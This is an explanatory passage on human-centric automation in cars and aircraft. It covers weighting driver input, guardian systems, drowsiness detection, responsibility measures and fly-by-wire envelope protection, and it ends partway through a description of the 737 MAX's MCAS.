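A hypothetical car would give less weight to a drowsy driver's distance estimates. It might rely more on the driver than on the camera to interpret a police officer's wave, but it would rely more on the radar than on the driver for distance. To avoid hitting pedestrians, it might brake when either the driver or a sensor reports one, even if the other disagrees. A designer could also exempt a firm press on the brake pedal from this weighing, so that the car always obeys it.

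Marathe and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier practice. They write that systems that accept human input have usually treated it as the correct answer whenever it was available. *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, a 2017 Army technical report by Marathe, Files and colleagues, adds that designers have typically assumed human input to be free of noise, and that they restricted people to simple signals, such as pressing a button, partly to make that assumption seem reasonable.

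The framework also breaks with the central principle of human-centred automation in aviation, which keeps the person in command, though how far it does so is unclear. In a statement from the US Army Research Laboratory, *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), Amar Marathe said that the framework preserves the human as a "primary, critical and central authority" and that it lets machines detect and mitigate human decisions that would lead to catastrophe. These claims can both be true if the person usually prevails and the machine steps in only in extreme cases, but how much authority the person keeps then depends on which cases the designer treats as extreme.

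### Measuring how reliable a person is

The 2018 paper reports that the framework increased both accuracy and throughput, the amount of work completed in a given time, in proof-of-concept simulations, which it describes as initial evidence. In a simulation, the programmer decides how reliable each person is, but with real people the software has to determine this, and the experiments in the 2017 report suggest that doing so is hard.

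In one task, volunteers watched photographs shown at two to ten a second and pressed a button when they saw a target. This is a fast way to search a large collection of images, but at two a second, a press within a second of a target could refer to either of two pictures. The researchers compared four statistical methods for matching presses to pictures. The ranking of 15 volunteers by performance changed with the method, so the choice of method partly determined whose answers would have counted for more.

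Another experiment used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software classified each picture from the viewer's brain signals and gave a confidence score for each classification. When confidence was high, errors on targets and on plain background pictures fell almost to zero, but errors on pictures of non-target items stayed high at every confidence level. Weighting the classifications by these scores would therefore have given great weight to many wrong ones.

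Marathe and colleagues acknowledge that measurements of people's bodies and behaviour often become inconsistent or invalid outside the laboratory. The car in the table needs such a measurement to detect that its driver's standard deviation has risen from 4 metres to 8. If it misclassifies an alert driver as drowsy, it discounts good information.

### Steering as a measurement

Drivers' steering indirectly reveals something about where they think the car is. A research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute uses this information to help a car that encounters conflicting lane markings, such as old paint beside new.

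The method applies the steering rule given at the start in reverse. If a driver steers one degree for every 10 centimetres the car is off-centre, a correction of two degrees to the left implies that the driver believes the car is 20 centimetres too far right. The software combines this estimate with its other readings using a Kalman filter, which repeats the weighted averaging many times a second and predicts how the car moves between readings. This takes no extra time or attention from the driver, who is already steering or suggesting how they would steer.

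RPI ISAAC Lab's *Symbiotic Human Autonomy Teaming Modeling, Evaluation, and Architectures* summarises results from two studies. In the first, from 2023, the car centred itself in an ambiguous lane only with the human input. For the second, *Generalized two-point visual control model of human steering for accurate state estimation* (2024) by Mai, Sears and colleagues, the group built a model of human steering with 85 percent less modelling error. Using this model, the software could estimate the car's sideways position to within 15 centimetres for every participant, despite biased readings from its lane camera. It could not estimate the position accurately with the older steering model.

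The quality of the information a driver provides depends as much on the car's model of the driver as on the driver. A two-degree steering correction could mean that the driver has seen a pothole. Software that took it as a sign that the car was badly positioned in its lane would draw the wrong conclusion, even though the driver steered well.

### Asking for sketches and labels

A machine can also ask people for information that its own sensors and maps lack. Burks, Ray and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *HARPS*, short for Human-Assisted Robotic Planning and Sensing. A simulated drone searches an area one kilometre square for a moving target, which travels faster than the drone when it is on a road. The drone has only a rough map. A person watches live pictures from cameras around the area and can help in three ways:

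- They can outline a region on the map and label it, for instance "Farm".
- They can volunteer a statement, such as that the target is inside the mountains.
- They can answer the drone's questions, such as "Is the target North of the Farm?", with yes, no or "I don't know".

The software simplifies each outline to a few corners, in one example reducing a hand-drawn shape of 661 points to four. It then calculates how likely a person is to describe each place on the map as near the region or to the north, south, east or west of it. A vague answer can therefore shift the drone's estimate of the target's position without being treated as an exact location. Each new label also gives the drone new questions to ask. Its planner is a POMDP, like the handover planners described earlier, and applies a small penalty for every question.

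Thirty-six people each tried three versions of the task, with up to 15 minutes to catch the target.

| Version | Successful searches |
|---|---|
| Drone alone | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Person only answers questions | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |
| Person only volunteers information | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Person does both | 35 of 36 (97.2%) |

(A table in the paper gives 45.5 percent for the drone alone, but no whole number of successes in 40 runs produces that figure.)

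Human help clearly made a difference. The gap between answering questions and volunteering information is small enough to be due to chance, but the result still counts against designs that let people respond only when asked, because a person may notice something important that the machine would not ask about. Doing both did not raise reported workload.

However, part of the improvement came from the cameras. Only the person could see their images, so the experiment compared a drone that had help from a person and seven extra camera views with a drone that had neither. Image-recognition software connected to the same cameras might have provided some of the same help.

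HARPS also assumes that a person's accuracy and availability are known in advance and never change. It therefore lacks the most important feature of the Army's framework, the ability to give people less weight as they tire. Burks and colleagues tested how much a wrong assumption about accuracy matters by simulating people of various accuracies. The assumed accuracy had no clear overall effect on the drone's success, though underestimating it seemed slightly better than overestimating it. People's true accuracy mattered more, and those who were right half the time were no real help. This suggests that a rough estimate of reliability may be good enough for some tasks, which would make the Army's approach easier to apply but also less necessary.

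In the simulations, the drone did best with about one new sketch a minute. At higher rates it did worse, because the extra labels gave the planner too many possible questions to consider in the time it had.

Waymo's staff provide similar input when they mark part of a city as blacked out, because one labelled region can replace hundreds of separate answers.

### Signals that nobody chose to send

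Questions interrupt people, so some researchers have tried to avoid asking them. In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) used brain signals, pupil size and gaze to teach a simulated car which roadside objects its passenger found interesting. The car was supposed to slow down near those objects so the passenger could look at them longer.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people rode through virtual streets and counted objects of one assigned category, such as grand pianos. When someone notices an object that matters to them, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response and the pupils often widen. Software learned to recognise this pattern in each person and labelled the objects they had seen as interesting or not. An image-comparison program then corrected labels that looked out of place and labelled similar objects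 the person had never seen.

The researchers next trained the driving software by reinforcement learning. It could speed up, slow down or hold its speed behind another car. It earned 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind that car and lost 10 for leaving this range. It also earned 3 points near an object labelled interesting and lost 1 near an object labelled uninteresting. The researchers added labelling errors at the rate measured for each person.

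For eight of the ten people, the car learned to linger near the interesting objects, keeping them in view about 20 percent longer on average than the uninteresting ones. It learned no such preference when the labels were random. It also failed to learn one for the other two people, because the software had labelled at least 95 percent of the uninteresting objects as interesting.

The experiment shows that a car can learn from such signals, but it is weak evidence that passengers would like the result. Nobody rode in the car after it had learned. The researchers counted an object as interesting if it belonged to the category they had assigned, whether or not the participant wanted to look at it. A passenger who stares at a crashed lorry may show much the same response but want to get away from it quickly. Shih and colleagues note that their system collected no new signals while the car was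 learning, so it was not closed-loop. They also consider scalp electrodes impractical for everyday use and suggest facial video, heart rate and the skin's electrical activity instead.

Passive signals save the passenger the effort of answering, but they also remove the choice of whether to answer. Someone who is asked a question can refuse or say that they don't know. If the car slows down in response to a reading of the passenger's pupils, the passenger may not realise they influenced it and cannot easily correct a misreading. A button to cancel the slowdown would restore much of the passenger's control.

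### How much a person determines

If a person is one source among several, it should be possible to calculate how much they contribute. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to do this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their measure is

responsibility = H(Z | automation) ÷ H(Z),

where Z is what the combined system finally does. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

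H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

which adds up over all possible outcomes, each with probability p. H(Z | automation) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows everything the automation sensed, concluded and recommended. In the model, only the person can account for that remainder.

Suppose software recommends "go" half the time and "stop" the other half, and a person makes the final decision. Before the recommendation, the uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. If the person follows the recommendation 95 percent of the time, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain after it, so the person's share of the information is 29 percent. The share falls to 8 percent if the person agrees 99 percent of the time, and to zero if the person always agrees, even with full authority to refuse.

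Douer and Meyer's own example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. An operator sees the classification, has some independent information and decides whether to fire. The model assumes that the operator is rational and knows how good the automation is. If the automation is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. At three times as good, it is close to zero, even though the operator still makes the final decision.

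The operator's share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about values. An operator who considers a mistaken attack far worse than the designers did will rely less on the automation's advice. When the automation was three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raised the operator's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

It made no difference in this model whether the system waited for the operator's approval or fired unless the operator stopped it. That result holds only because the model leaves out time, so the operator always responds before the system acts.

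A more basic weakness is that the model measures a person's influence over many decisions, not their care or good judgement. A person who checks every recommendation carefully and agrees with all of them gets the same score as one who approves them without looking. A person who ignores the software and flips a coin scores 100 percent. The measure is most useful as a warning to designers. If a planned job gives the operator a share of 5 percent, the operator is unlikely to be an effective safeguard, whatever the job description requires. Douer and Meyer add that people who contribute so little may lose motivation, or interfere more than they should in order to feel involved.

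### Who carries the blame

A serious objection to treating people as sensors is that people, unlike sensors, can be prosecuted. A car could give its driver's judgement 6 percent of the weight, and the law could still hold the driver fully responsible for the outcome. Douer and Meyer warn of this kind of mismatch between a person's assigned duties and their real influence. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

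Marathe and colleagues acknowledge the debate about authority and accountability, but say that whether a person should prevail depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable as engineering. In the Katy crash, software that weighed the accelerator pedal against its cameras and map might not have driven the car into the house. But it does not settle who is responsible when software discounts a driver's correct input.

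The responsibility measure can't settle it either, because it averages over many cases and a court has to judge one. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that applies to single events. It scores a person's responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's action to matter. Suppose a driver fails to brake and the car hits something. If braking would have prevented the crash, N is 0 and the driver's score is 1. If the car would have ignored the brake pedal because it had classified the driver as unfit, that rule would have had to change first, so N is 1 and the score is a half. Douer and Meyer find this measure of limited use to designers because it looks back at a known event, but courts also judge known events. The exact fraction is arbitrary, but it is worth asking after a crash whether the driver's action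 could have changed anything.

Having little influence over the car does not always excuse the driver. The Ford driver in Philadelphia had been drinking. If her car had detected this and given her steering less weight, she would have had little influence over the last few seconds but would still have been to blame for driving drunk. A driver whom the software wrongly classified as drowsy has done nothing comparable, and the manufacturer should answer for the consequences.

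To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a record of how much weight the car gave the driver's input and on what evidence. The driver also needs to be told at the time, because otherwise they will go on believing that they are in charge. If they know the car has stopped relying on their judgement, they can pull over and rest, or object that the camera is wrong.

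## Cars built around the driver: MIT's prototype and guardian systems

In the US Army's framework, measurements of a driver's condition determine how much weight their information gets. A human-centric design includes the driver as part of the system and uses similar measurements to determine what help they need. For example, the car might warn a driver sooner if they are looking at a phone, or brake earlier if their foot is far from the pedal.

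Designing automation around the driver is an older idea than using cameras to watch the driver. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, proposed building adaptive cruise control around the way drivers switch between holding a speed, following another car and braking. This would make the automation easier for drivers to predict. They also distinguished task automation, which a driver switches on to save effort, from response automation, which switches on automatically to prevent a crash. MIT's prototype car mainly does task automation, and Toyota's guardian systems do response automation.

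### What MIT's car does

*Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Fridman, 2019) describes a car that MIT researchers developed with funding from Veoneer, a maker of car-safety electronics. The car relies on cameras and neural networks, and thirty times a second it estimates where the driver is looking, how hard they are thinking and what they are doing, such as texting.

MIT's prototype combines what it observes about the driver with what its outward cameras detect to produce a single estimate of risk. The estimate rises if the driver keeps glancing at a phone while steering, or if a pedestrian appears while the car is steering. The car tells the driver about changes in risk by voice and shows on a screen what it has detected and how uncertain it is. The driver and the car can each pass control to the other through spoken commands or force on the steering wheel. Although control is traded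 in this way, the driver remains responsible throughout.

A second neural network, trained on the driver's steering, checks the main driving system. If their outputs differ, the car can prompt the driver to decide. Fridman calls this arrangement "arguing machines". It partly addresses the problem that a car may underestimate its own error rate, because a difference between the outputs is a warning sign even when both networks have high confidence. It doesn't detect errors when both make the same mistake.

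Fridman sets out seven principles and contrasts each with what he considers the traditional approach.

| Principle | Traditional approach, according to Fridman | MIT's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Shared autonomy | Perfect the maps, sensors and planning, and leave the driver out | Does much of the driving but keeps the driver involved and responsible |
| Learning from data | Use machine learning for little beyond recognising the scene | Uses neural networks throughout, with regular retraining on recent drives |
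| Human sensing | Measure little or nothing about the driver | Estimates gaze, mental load and activity |
| Shared perception and control | Treat the driver as an unpredictable disturbance | Combines road and driver data, and informs the driver of risks |
| Deep personalisation | Make every car behave alike | Adapts its choice of path to the driver, and uses their name and a tone of voice that has caught their attention before |
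| Imperfect by design | Aim for perfection and avoid revealing uncertainty | Explains its limits by voice and on screen |
| System-level experience | Develop and test components separately | Aims for safety and enjoyment in the drive as a whole |

The principles rest on Fridman's belief that managing a person's trust and attention is clearly easier than solving driving perfectly. He lists 15 technologies and gives his own judgement of how good each must be. A fully automated car needs "exceptional" performance in 11 of them, including mapping and planning, so it must handle even the rarest 1 percent of cases. A shared car needs only "good" performance in those 11, but must be exceptional at sensing the driver, communicating, collaborating and personalising.

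The prototype shows that one car can perform all these functions together. The paper reports no trial with ordinary drivers and no crash data, so the claim that such a car would keep people attentive and safe remains unproven. Fridman also writes that showing the driver what the car sees proved "the most powerful method of communication", but he gives no measurements. A driver who studies that display is looking away from the road, which could cancel the benefit.

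Personalisation also has drawbacks. A car that imitates its owner's driving may learn to follow other cars too closely, and anyone who borrows it will find its behaviour harder to predict. Fridman compares the owner to a horse trainer, who is partly responsible for how the horse behaves, but he does not offer this as a legal rule.

### Why the car needs to know its driver

Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, gives the clearest argument for sensing the driver. An ordinary emergency braking system waits until the driver is plainly too late. If it could predict that the driver would be late, it could brake sooner.

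Delaying braking by one second can make a large difference. A car travelling at 108 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, so it just avoids a stationary lorry if it starts braking at that distance. If it waits one more second for the driver to react, it hits the lorry at about 74 km/h. But a car that always braked at the first opportunity would annoy attentive drivers who were about to brake or steer round the lorry. Evidence that the driver is inattentive is a reason for the car to brake without waiting.

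Inagaki cites a 1979 study of American crashes in which failures to notice or understand something were a definite cause of 41 percent of the crashes that investigators examined in depth. Poor decisions were a definite cause of 29 percent. Nobody can observe these failures directly, but a driver's body and behaviour give clues to some of them:

- Pressure sensors in the seat can distinguish a driver who is ready to brake from one who has both feet on the floor, perhaps because they expect the cruise control to handle everything.
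- The number of times a lorry driver has checked the side mirror in the past ten seconds can reveal a planned lane change a couple of seconds before it starts.
- Hard thinking can cool the tip of the nose, which an infrared camera can measure. But tension cools it too, and the measure works well only for some people.

The driver's intentions matter as much as their alertness. Suppose an alert driver wants to overtake and keeps checking the mirror for a gap, so they pay less attention to the car in front. Inagaki's system would prepare the emergency brake and apply it at once if that car slowed sharply. If it didn't, the driver would never notice the preparation.

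Inagaki proposes that the car increase its help in steps. It first improves the driver's awareness of the situation, then warns them if their behaviour doesn't fit the traffic, and takes control only if the warning fails or there is no time for one. He acknowledges that no sensing method works for everyone and that engineers must tune the methods to each driver.

### Testing sleepy drivers in Tsukuba

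A car can also learn about its driver by acting and observing the response. Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, in *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, tested this at the University of Tsukuba in a simulated car that kept itself in lane but required hands on the wheel. Its lane-centring was weak enough for a drowsy driver to push it off course by accident. The car then responded in stages:

1. When the software predicted that the car would leave its lane within a second, it steered the car parallel to the lane marking, half a metre inside it. It deliberately did not return to the centre.
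2. It waited ten seconds for the driver to steer back to the centre, as an attentive driver normally would.
3. If the driver did nothing, the software concluded that they were not supervising. It steered back to the centre and braked gently to a stop, unless the driver pressed the accelerator.

Engineers call this method, which needs no camera, dual control because the first correction both keeps the car safe and tests the driver.

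Twenty students had lunch without caffeine and then drove for an hour at 100 km/h on a straight, monotonous simulated motorway, in a room at 26°C. Sixteen provided usable data. Three assessors rated the drivers' drowsiness from their faces every 20 seconds, and all 16 drivers reached the highest of five levels at least once, with their eyelids almost closed or their head dropping.

The system worked very well as a safety device. It made 129 first-stage corrections, and the car never left its lane. In four cases it stopped the car completely with an extremely drowsy driver at the wheel. It was much worse at judging the driver's condition.

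| Driver's condition | Software concluded that the driver was not supervising | Software concluded that the driver was supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely drowsy | 12 | 21 |
| Less drowsy | 18 | 78 |

The software missed 21 of the 33 cases of extreme drowsiness, and 18 of its 30 alarms were false. Its classifications were correct 70 percent of the time, but classifying the driver as supervising every time would have been correct 74 percent of the time.

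These results depend partly on the researchers' threshold for drowsiness. In 11 of the 18 false alarms, the driver was at the second-highest level of drowsiness, and most people would want a car to intervene then too. If those alarms count as correct, the share of correct alarms rises from 40 to 77 percent. By the same standard, though, the software detected only 23 of 90 drowsy drivers, or 26 percent.

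In 15 of the 21 missed cases, the driver passed the test by accident. One hand had slipped off the wheel, and the driver noticed at once and steered back within the ten seconds, so the software classified someone who had just been nearly asleep as a competent supervisor.

Detection was also slow. Nine drivers eventually failed the test, on average 6.6 minutes after they first became extremely drowsy. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 11 kilometres in that time. The design caused the delay, because the test began only when the car was about to leave its lane, which the lane-centring usually prevented. Better lane-centring would make the car safer from moment to moment but give it even fewer chances to detect that its driver was asleep.

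A camera could probably have helped, because the driver's eyes were no more than 20 percent open at the start of 87 of the 129 corrections. Saito and colleagues recommend combining their test with direct measurements of the driver, and they describe stopping in the lane as a last resort. The simulated road had no bends, so the success at preventing lane departures may not carry over fully to real roads.

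### Staying close to the driver's command

In the Tsukuba car, the automation does most of the steering and checks on the person. In a guardian system, the person drives and the automation checks on them. Toyota Research Institute (2019) describes its Guardian system as leaving the driver in control except when it anticipates or detects an imminent crash. MIT researchers call a similar approach parallel autonomy. Its basic rule is an optimisation:

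choose u to minimise (u − u_h)², subject to P(collision) ≤ p_max.

Here u_h is the driver's command, u is the command the car carries out, and p_max is the highest acceptable probability of a collision. Suppose the designer has set p_max at 1 percent, and a driver waiting to turn across traffic accelerates into a gap that is too small. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Possible acceleration | Difference from the driver's command | Chance of collision | Result |
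|---|---|---|---|
| +2 m/s² (the driver's command) | 0 | 20% | Not allowed |
| 0 | 2 | 5% | Not allowed |
| −1 m/s² | 3 | 0.8% | Chosen |
| −4 m/s² | 6 | 0.1% | Allowed, but further from the command |

If the gap were large enough, the car would carry out the driver's command unchanged. The designer's choice of limit determines how intrusive the guardian is. With a limit of 5 percent, the car in the example would hold its speed, and with a limit of 0.5 percent it would brake hard.

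The version by Schwarting and colleagues controls both steering and acceleration. It plans almost nine seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. Because the driver's intentions nine seconds from now are unknown, it follows the current command closely for about the first half-second of the plan, then relies increasingly on a smooth path along the road. It represents other vehicles as ellipses that grow as predictions become less certain, and keeps the car outside them.

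The researchers tested the system at 50 simulated junctions with random traffic. A person using a real steering wheel and pedals deliberately gave dangerous commands, and no collisions occurred. When a calm driver waited at a junction for longer than necessary, the software let them wait. But the simulation supplied the positions of the road edges and other cars, so the test gives little evidence of how the system would cope with poor sensor data. The researchers left real-car tests for later, and a related MIT paper by Naser, Dorhout and colleagues describes a Toyota Prius V converted for this research.

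### From the test track to the road

Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, tested a simpler version in a real car. Their software calculates a safety margin, h, from the car's position in the lane and the direction it is pointing, and applies the rule

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a number the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h were simply the distance to the lane edge and α were 1 per second, a car one metre from the edge could drift towards it at up to 1 metre per second, and a car 20 centimetres away at only 0.2. The software chooses the steering angle closest to the driver's that obeys the rule. This takes so little computation that the car did it 200 times a second.

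On a closed track, a driver tried to steer out of a 3.5-metre-wide lane that existed only in the software. At speeds of 22 to 36 km/h, the car stayed inside the lane every time and the sideways forces remained modest. Higher speeds would require a better model of the tyres and steering.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of rule to help a driver drift a car round a closed course without spinning. The aim is to help drivers whose cars slide on snow. More elaborate planners can also do this, but they may need faster computers than ordinary cars have, and they sometimes fail to find a usable answer.

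Toyota has also based a test of Guardian on a real crash. One of its test cars was collecting data under manual control when it was caught in a three-car collision on a California motorway, in which nobody was hurt. The company recreated the scene on a test track with a soft dummy car and found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away. Braking is not always the safest response, as this example shows, but a single crash that the engineers already knew in detail is a weak test.

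In 2019 Toyota planned to make Guardian standard on its e-Palette shuttles, yet the 2025 experiments still took place on closed courses. Parts of the idea have reached the road separately. Automatic emergency braking is the simplest guardian, and its large reduction in rear-end injury crashes is the best evidence that the approach works. In October 2026 Subaru showed experimental cars that steer to a safe place at the roadside if the driver is incapacitated, and News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System* reports that the company plans to sell the system by the late 2020s. Tesla has released a feature that takes control from the driver in an emergency, according to AutoSpies' *Tesla Quietly Rolls Out New Feature To Seize Control From The Driver* (2026).

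Toyota's researchers also have in mind a version of Guardian that goes well beyond minimal intervention. In MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, John Leonard describes the system detecting an unaware driver, driving the car itself and later offering control back. A driver who accepts has been out of the loop, so this version has the same problems as a takeover request.

### Wrong readings and private data

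Even a good drowsiness detector would produce many false alarms, because most drivers are alert. Suppose that drivers are dangerously drowsy in 100 of 10,000 checks. A detector that catches 90 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so drivers would not tolerate a car that pulled over at every alarm.

Inagaki's stepped approach is a reasonable way to reduce the harm from false alarms. A false reading does little harm if it only makes the car prepare its brakes or ask the driver a question. The car can save stronger actions for when it detects several signs of drowsiness together, such as closed eyes and no response to a warning. However, this approach doesn't help drowsy drivers whom the detector misses.

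Privacy is harder to protect if the car learns from its driver over time. Fridman wants to understand the driver both from moment to moment and over months and years, and to store synchronised recordings of the road and the cabin for training. Such recordings could reveal illness, arguments or drinking, and insurers, employers and the police might want them. Manufacturers could process the images inside the car and delete them at once. That is enough to detect a driver's closed eyes, but it would give up much of the training data Fridman's approach depends on. The Tsukuba test is less intrusive because it uses only the car's movements and the driver's steering, but its detection was slow and unreliable as a result.

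### When the driver was right

Inagaki sees no serious objection to giving a car the authority to act when its driver cannot, for instance because they have fainted. Giving it the authority to prevent a driver from doing what they want is more controversial.

His example is a driver about to change lanes who has not noticed a much faster car coming up behind. The car could make the steering wheel slightly harder to turn, which he calls soft protection, or almost impossible to turn, which he calls hard protection. A driver who is sure the lane is clear may push through soft protection and crash. Hard protection would prevent that crash, but it could surprise the driver and would be dangerous if the car were wrong.

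The lane-keeping guardian, like a strong motor on a shared wheel, could steer the car back towards a hazard that only the driver has seen, because its software accounts only for the lane edges. The driver could not overcome this by turning the wheel harder, because the test car had no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Vörös and colleagues did not study how to determine what the driver intends, which they leave to separate software.

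*CARPAL* (2020) describes software that predicts where the driver is heading and estimates how useful the prediction is for deciding whether to intervene. But predicting a swerve doesn't show whether it is justified. A car needs good evidence of danger before it overpowers its driver, so it could use hard protection when it detects another car alongside and soft protection at a painted line. The driver may still have to choose between a hazard the car has detected and one it has missed.

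Unwanted interventions also affect whether people use the system. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) notes that users do not consistently accept automation that intervenes more to make a task succeed. Drivers may switch off a guardian that interferes too often, or rely too much on one that works well. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Toyota's Ryan Eustice replies that Guardian keeps the driver engaged all the time. Steering requires more involvement than watching, but a driver who expects the car to prevent a crash may still follow too closely or look at a phone.

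### Would full automation be better?

If fully automated cars become much safer than people, keeping people at the wheel will cause avoidable deaths. Fridman's bet also looks riskier than it did in 2019, because robotaxis now carry paying passengers without anyone managing a driver's attention.

A guardian can help in places where full automation is unavailable or too expensive. As an invented example, suppose that guardians prevent 30 percent of crashes in the cars that have them, and that those cars do half of all driving. Guardians would then prevent 15 percent of all crashes. If full automation prevents 80 percent of crashes in the cars that use it but does only a tenth of all driving, it would prevent 8 percent. It would have to do about 19 percent of all driving to match the guardians. Leonard expects widespread robotaxis to take much longer than many people have forecast, which would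 favour guardians for now.

A manufacturer can pursue both guardian systems and full automation. Toyota Research Institute has developed Guardian alongside a fully automated system called Chauffeur, and has demonstrated both on a single car with the same sensors and software. In June 2026, Toyota bought a minority stake in Tier IV, a Level 4 automation company (Vimal, 2026, *Toyota backs Tier IV in level 4 autonomous vehicle push*). *Toyota and Waymo advance autonomous driving collaboration* (Leggett, 2026) describes the next steps in Toyota's work with Waymo, announced in October 2026.

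Toyota also designed Guardian to supervise an automated driving system from any company. It would then check the system's commands as it checks a person's. Such a backup would need at least some sensors of its own, because if it shared all its cameras with the driving system, it would miss the same obstacles.

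## Aircraft: who has the last word in the cockpit

Inagaki's two kinds of protection for a car, a steering wheel that resists the driver and one that will hardly turn, have older counterparts in airliners. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners resist a pilot who approaches a dangerous bank or a stall. Airbus's do not let the pilot go past the limit in normal operation. Both companies say they build the cockpit around the pilot, but they disagree about what a human-centric design should do when the pilot and the automation conflict.

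### The pilot in command

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, started from the rule that the pilot bears final responsibility for the flight. US regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority to match. Billings derived the other principles from that one:

- To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that fly.
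- To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must be predictable, because a pilot can recognise a failure only by knowing what normal behaviour looks like.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, since people fail too.
- Each must know what the other is trying to do.

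Accident rates were level or falling at the time, but Billings saw a new kind of accident emerging. In Detroit, a Northwest Airlines crew apparently skipped a check of the aircraft's settings before take-off, and the automatic system that should have warned them failed. Designers had meant such warnings as a backup, but after years of reliable service crews were treating them as their main safeguard. In Bangalore, the automation of an Indian Airlines A320 worked as designed, but in a mode unsafe for that landing.

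One way to keep the pilot involved is "management by consent", in which the machine proposes an action and carries it out only once the pilot agrees. For example, a flight computer might work out a route around a storm and then wait for the pilot to accept it. Wilson and colleagues trace the idea to Billings's report and note that it requires at least some awareness from the pilot. Management by consent corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale described earlier.

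A pilot's consent takes time, so requiring it suits some tasks much better than others. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes four nested loops of automation. The innermost holds values such as speed and heading and responds in about half a second. Guidance takes about 15 seconds, navigation a minute and air traffic management ten minutes. A pilot has time to approve a new route but not a correction every half second, so for the fastest loop designers have to settle in advance whether the pilot or the automation prevails.

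### Limits that hold and limits that give way

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick or wheel sends a signal to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely, and envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within that range. Like a guardian system in a car, this software leaves the person in control until it detects danger. *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness*, from the University of Illinois, describes a prototype that extends this approach to the whole cockpit, with automation that monitors the pilot and intervenes when needed.

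On an Airbus A320 in normal operation, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side can bank the aircraft no further than 67 degrees. Pulling it fully back produces at most 2.5 g, or two and a half times the usual load on the wings. The computer also stops raising the nose before the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and stalls, losing lift. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back once the bank passes 35 degrees, and the column gets heavier near a stall, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go further.

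The hard limit helps most when a crew suddenly sees a hillside ahead. An Airbus pilot can pull the sidestick fully back and get nearly all the lift the wing can produce. Without the limit, the pilot has to stop just short of a stall by feel, while under extreme stress.

The argument for the soft limit is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and its autopilot compensated until it could no longer do so. Billings lists this among the accidents in which crews did not notice that automation had reached its limits. The aircraft rolled over and fell about 9 kilometres. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, and landed safely.

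A little extra load can make the pull-out from a dive much tighter. At 540 km/h, an aircraft pulling 2.5 g at the bottom of the dive follows a curve with a radius of about 1,500 metres, compared with about 900 metres at 3.5 g. But a hard limit on bank might have kept the 747 from rolling over. Accident records can't establish which approach is safer, because crashes are rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

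A hard limit also depends on accurate sensor data. In 2008, faulty data about the angle of the airflow led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push its nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. If the computers detect unreliable data, they turn off some of the protections, so the pilot loses them in an already confusing situation. This happened to Air France Flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which the protections would normally have prevented.

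Pilots may also have to choose between a machine and another person. Boy describes how authority shifted from controllers on the ground to TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while their TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller, while the other crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS.

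### How one sensor moved the tail of the 737 MAX

The A320 changed the pilot's job from controlling the flight path to managing the systems that control it, and Boy writes that everything went right once people understood this. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had to manage a system they did not know existed.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual conditions, such as near a stall. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Indonesia's accident investigators add in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that Boeing also used MCAS because the MAX had to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots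 would need no simulator training to switch.

The original MCAS worked like this:

1. A vane on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.
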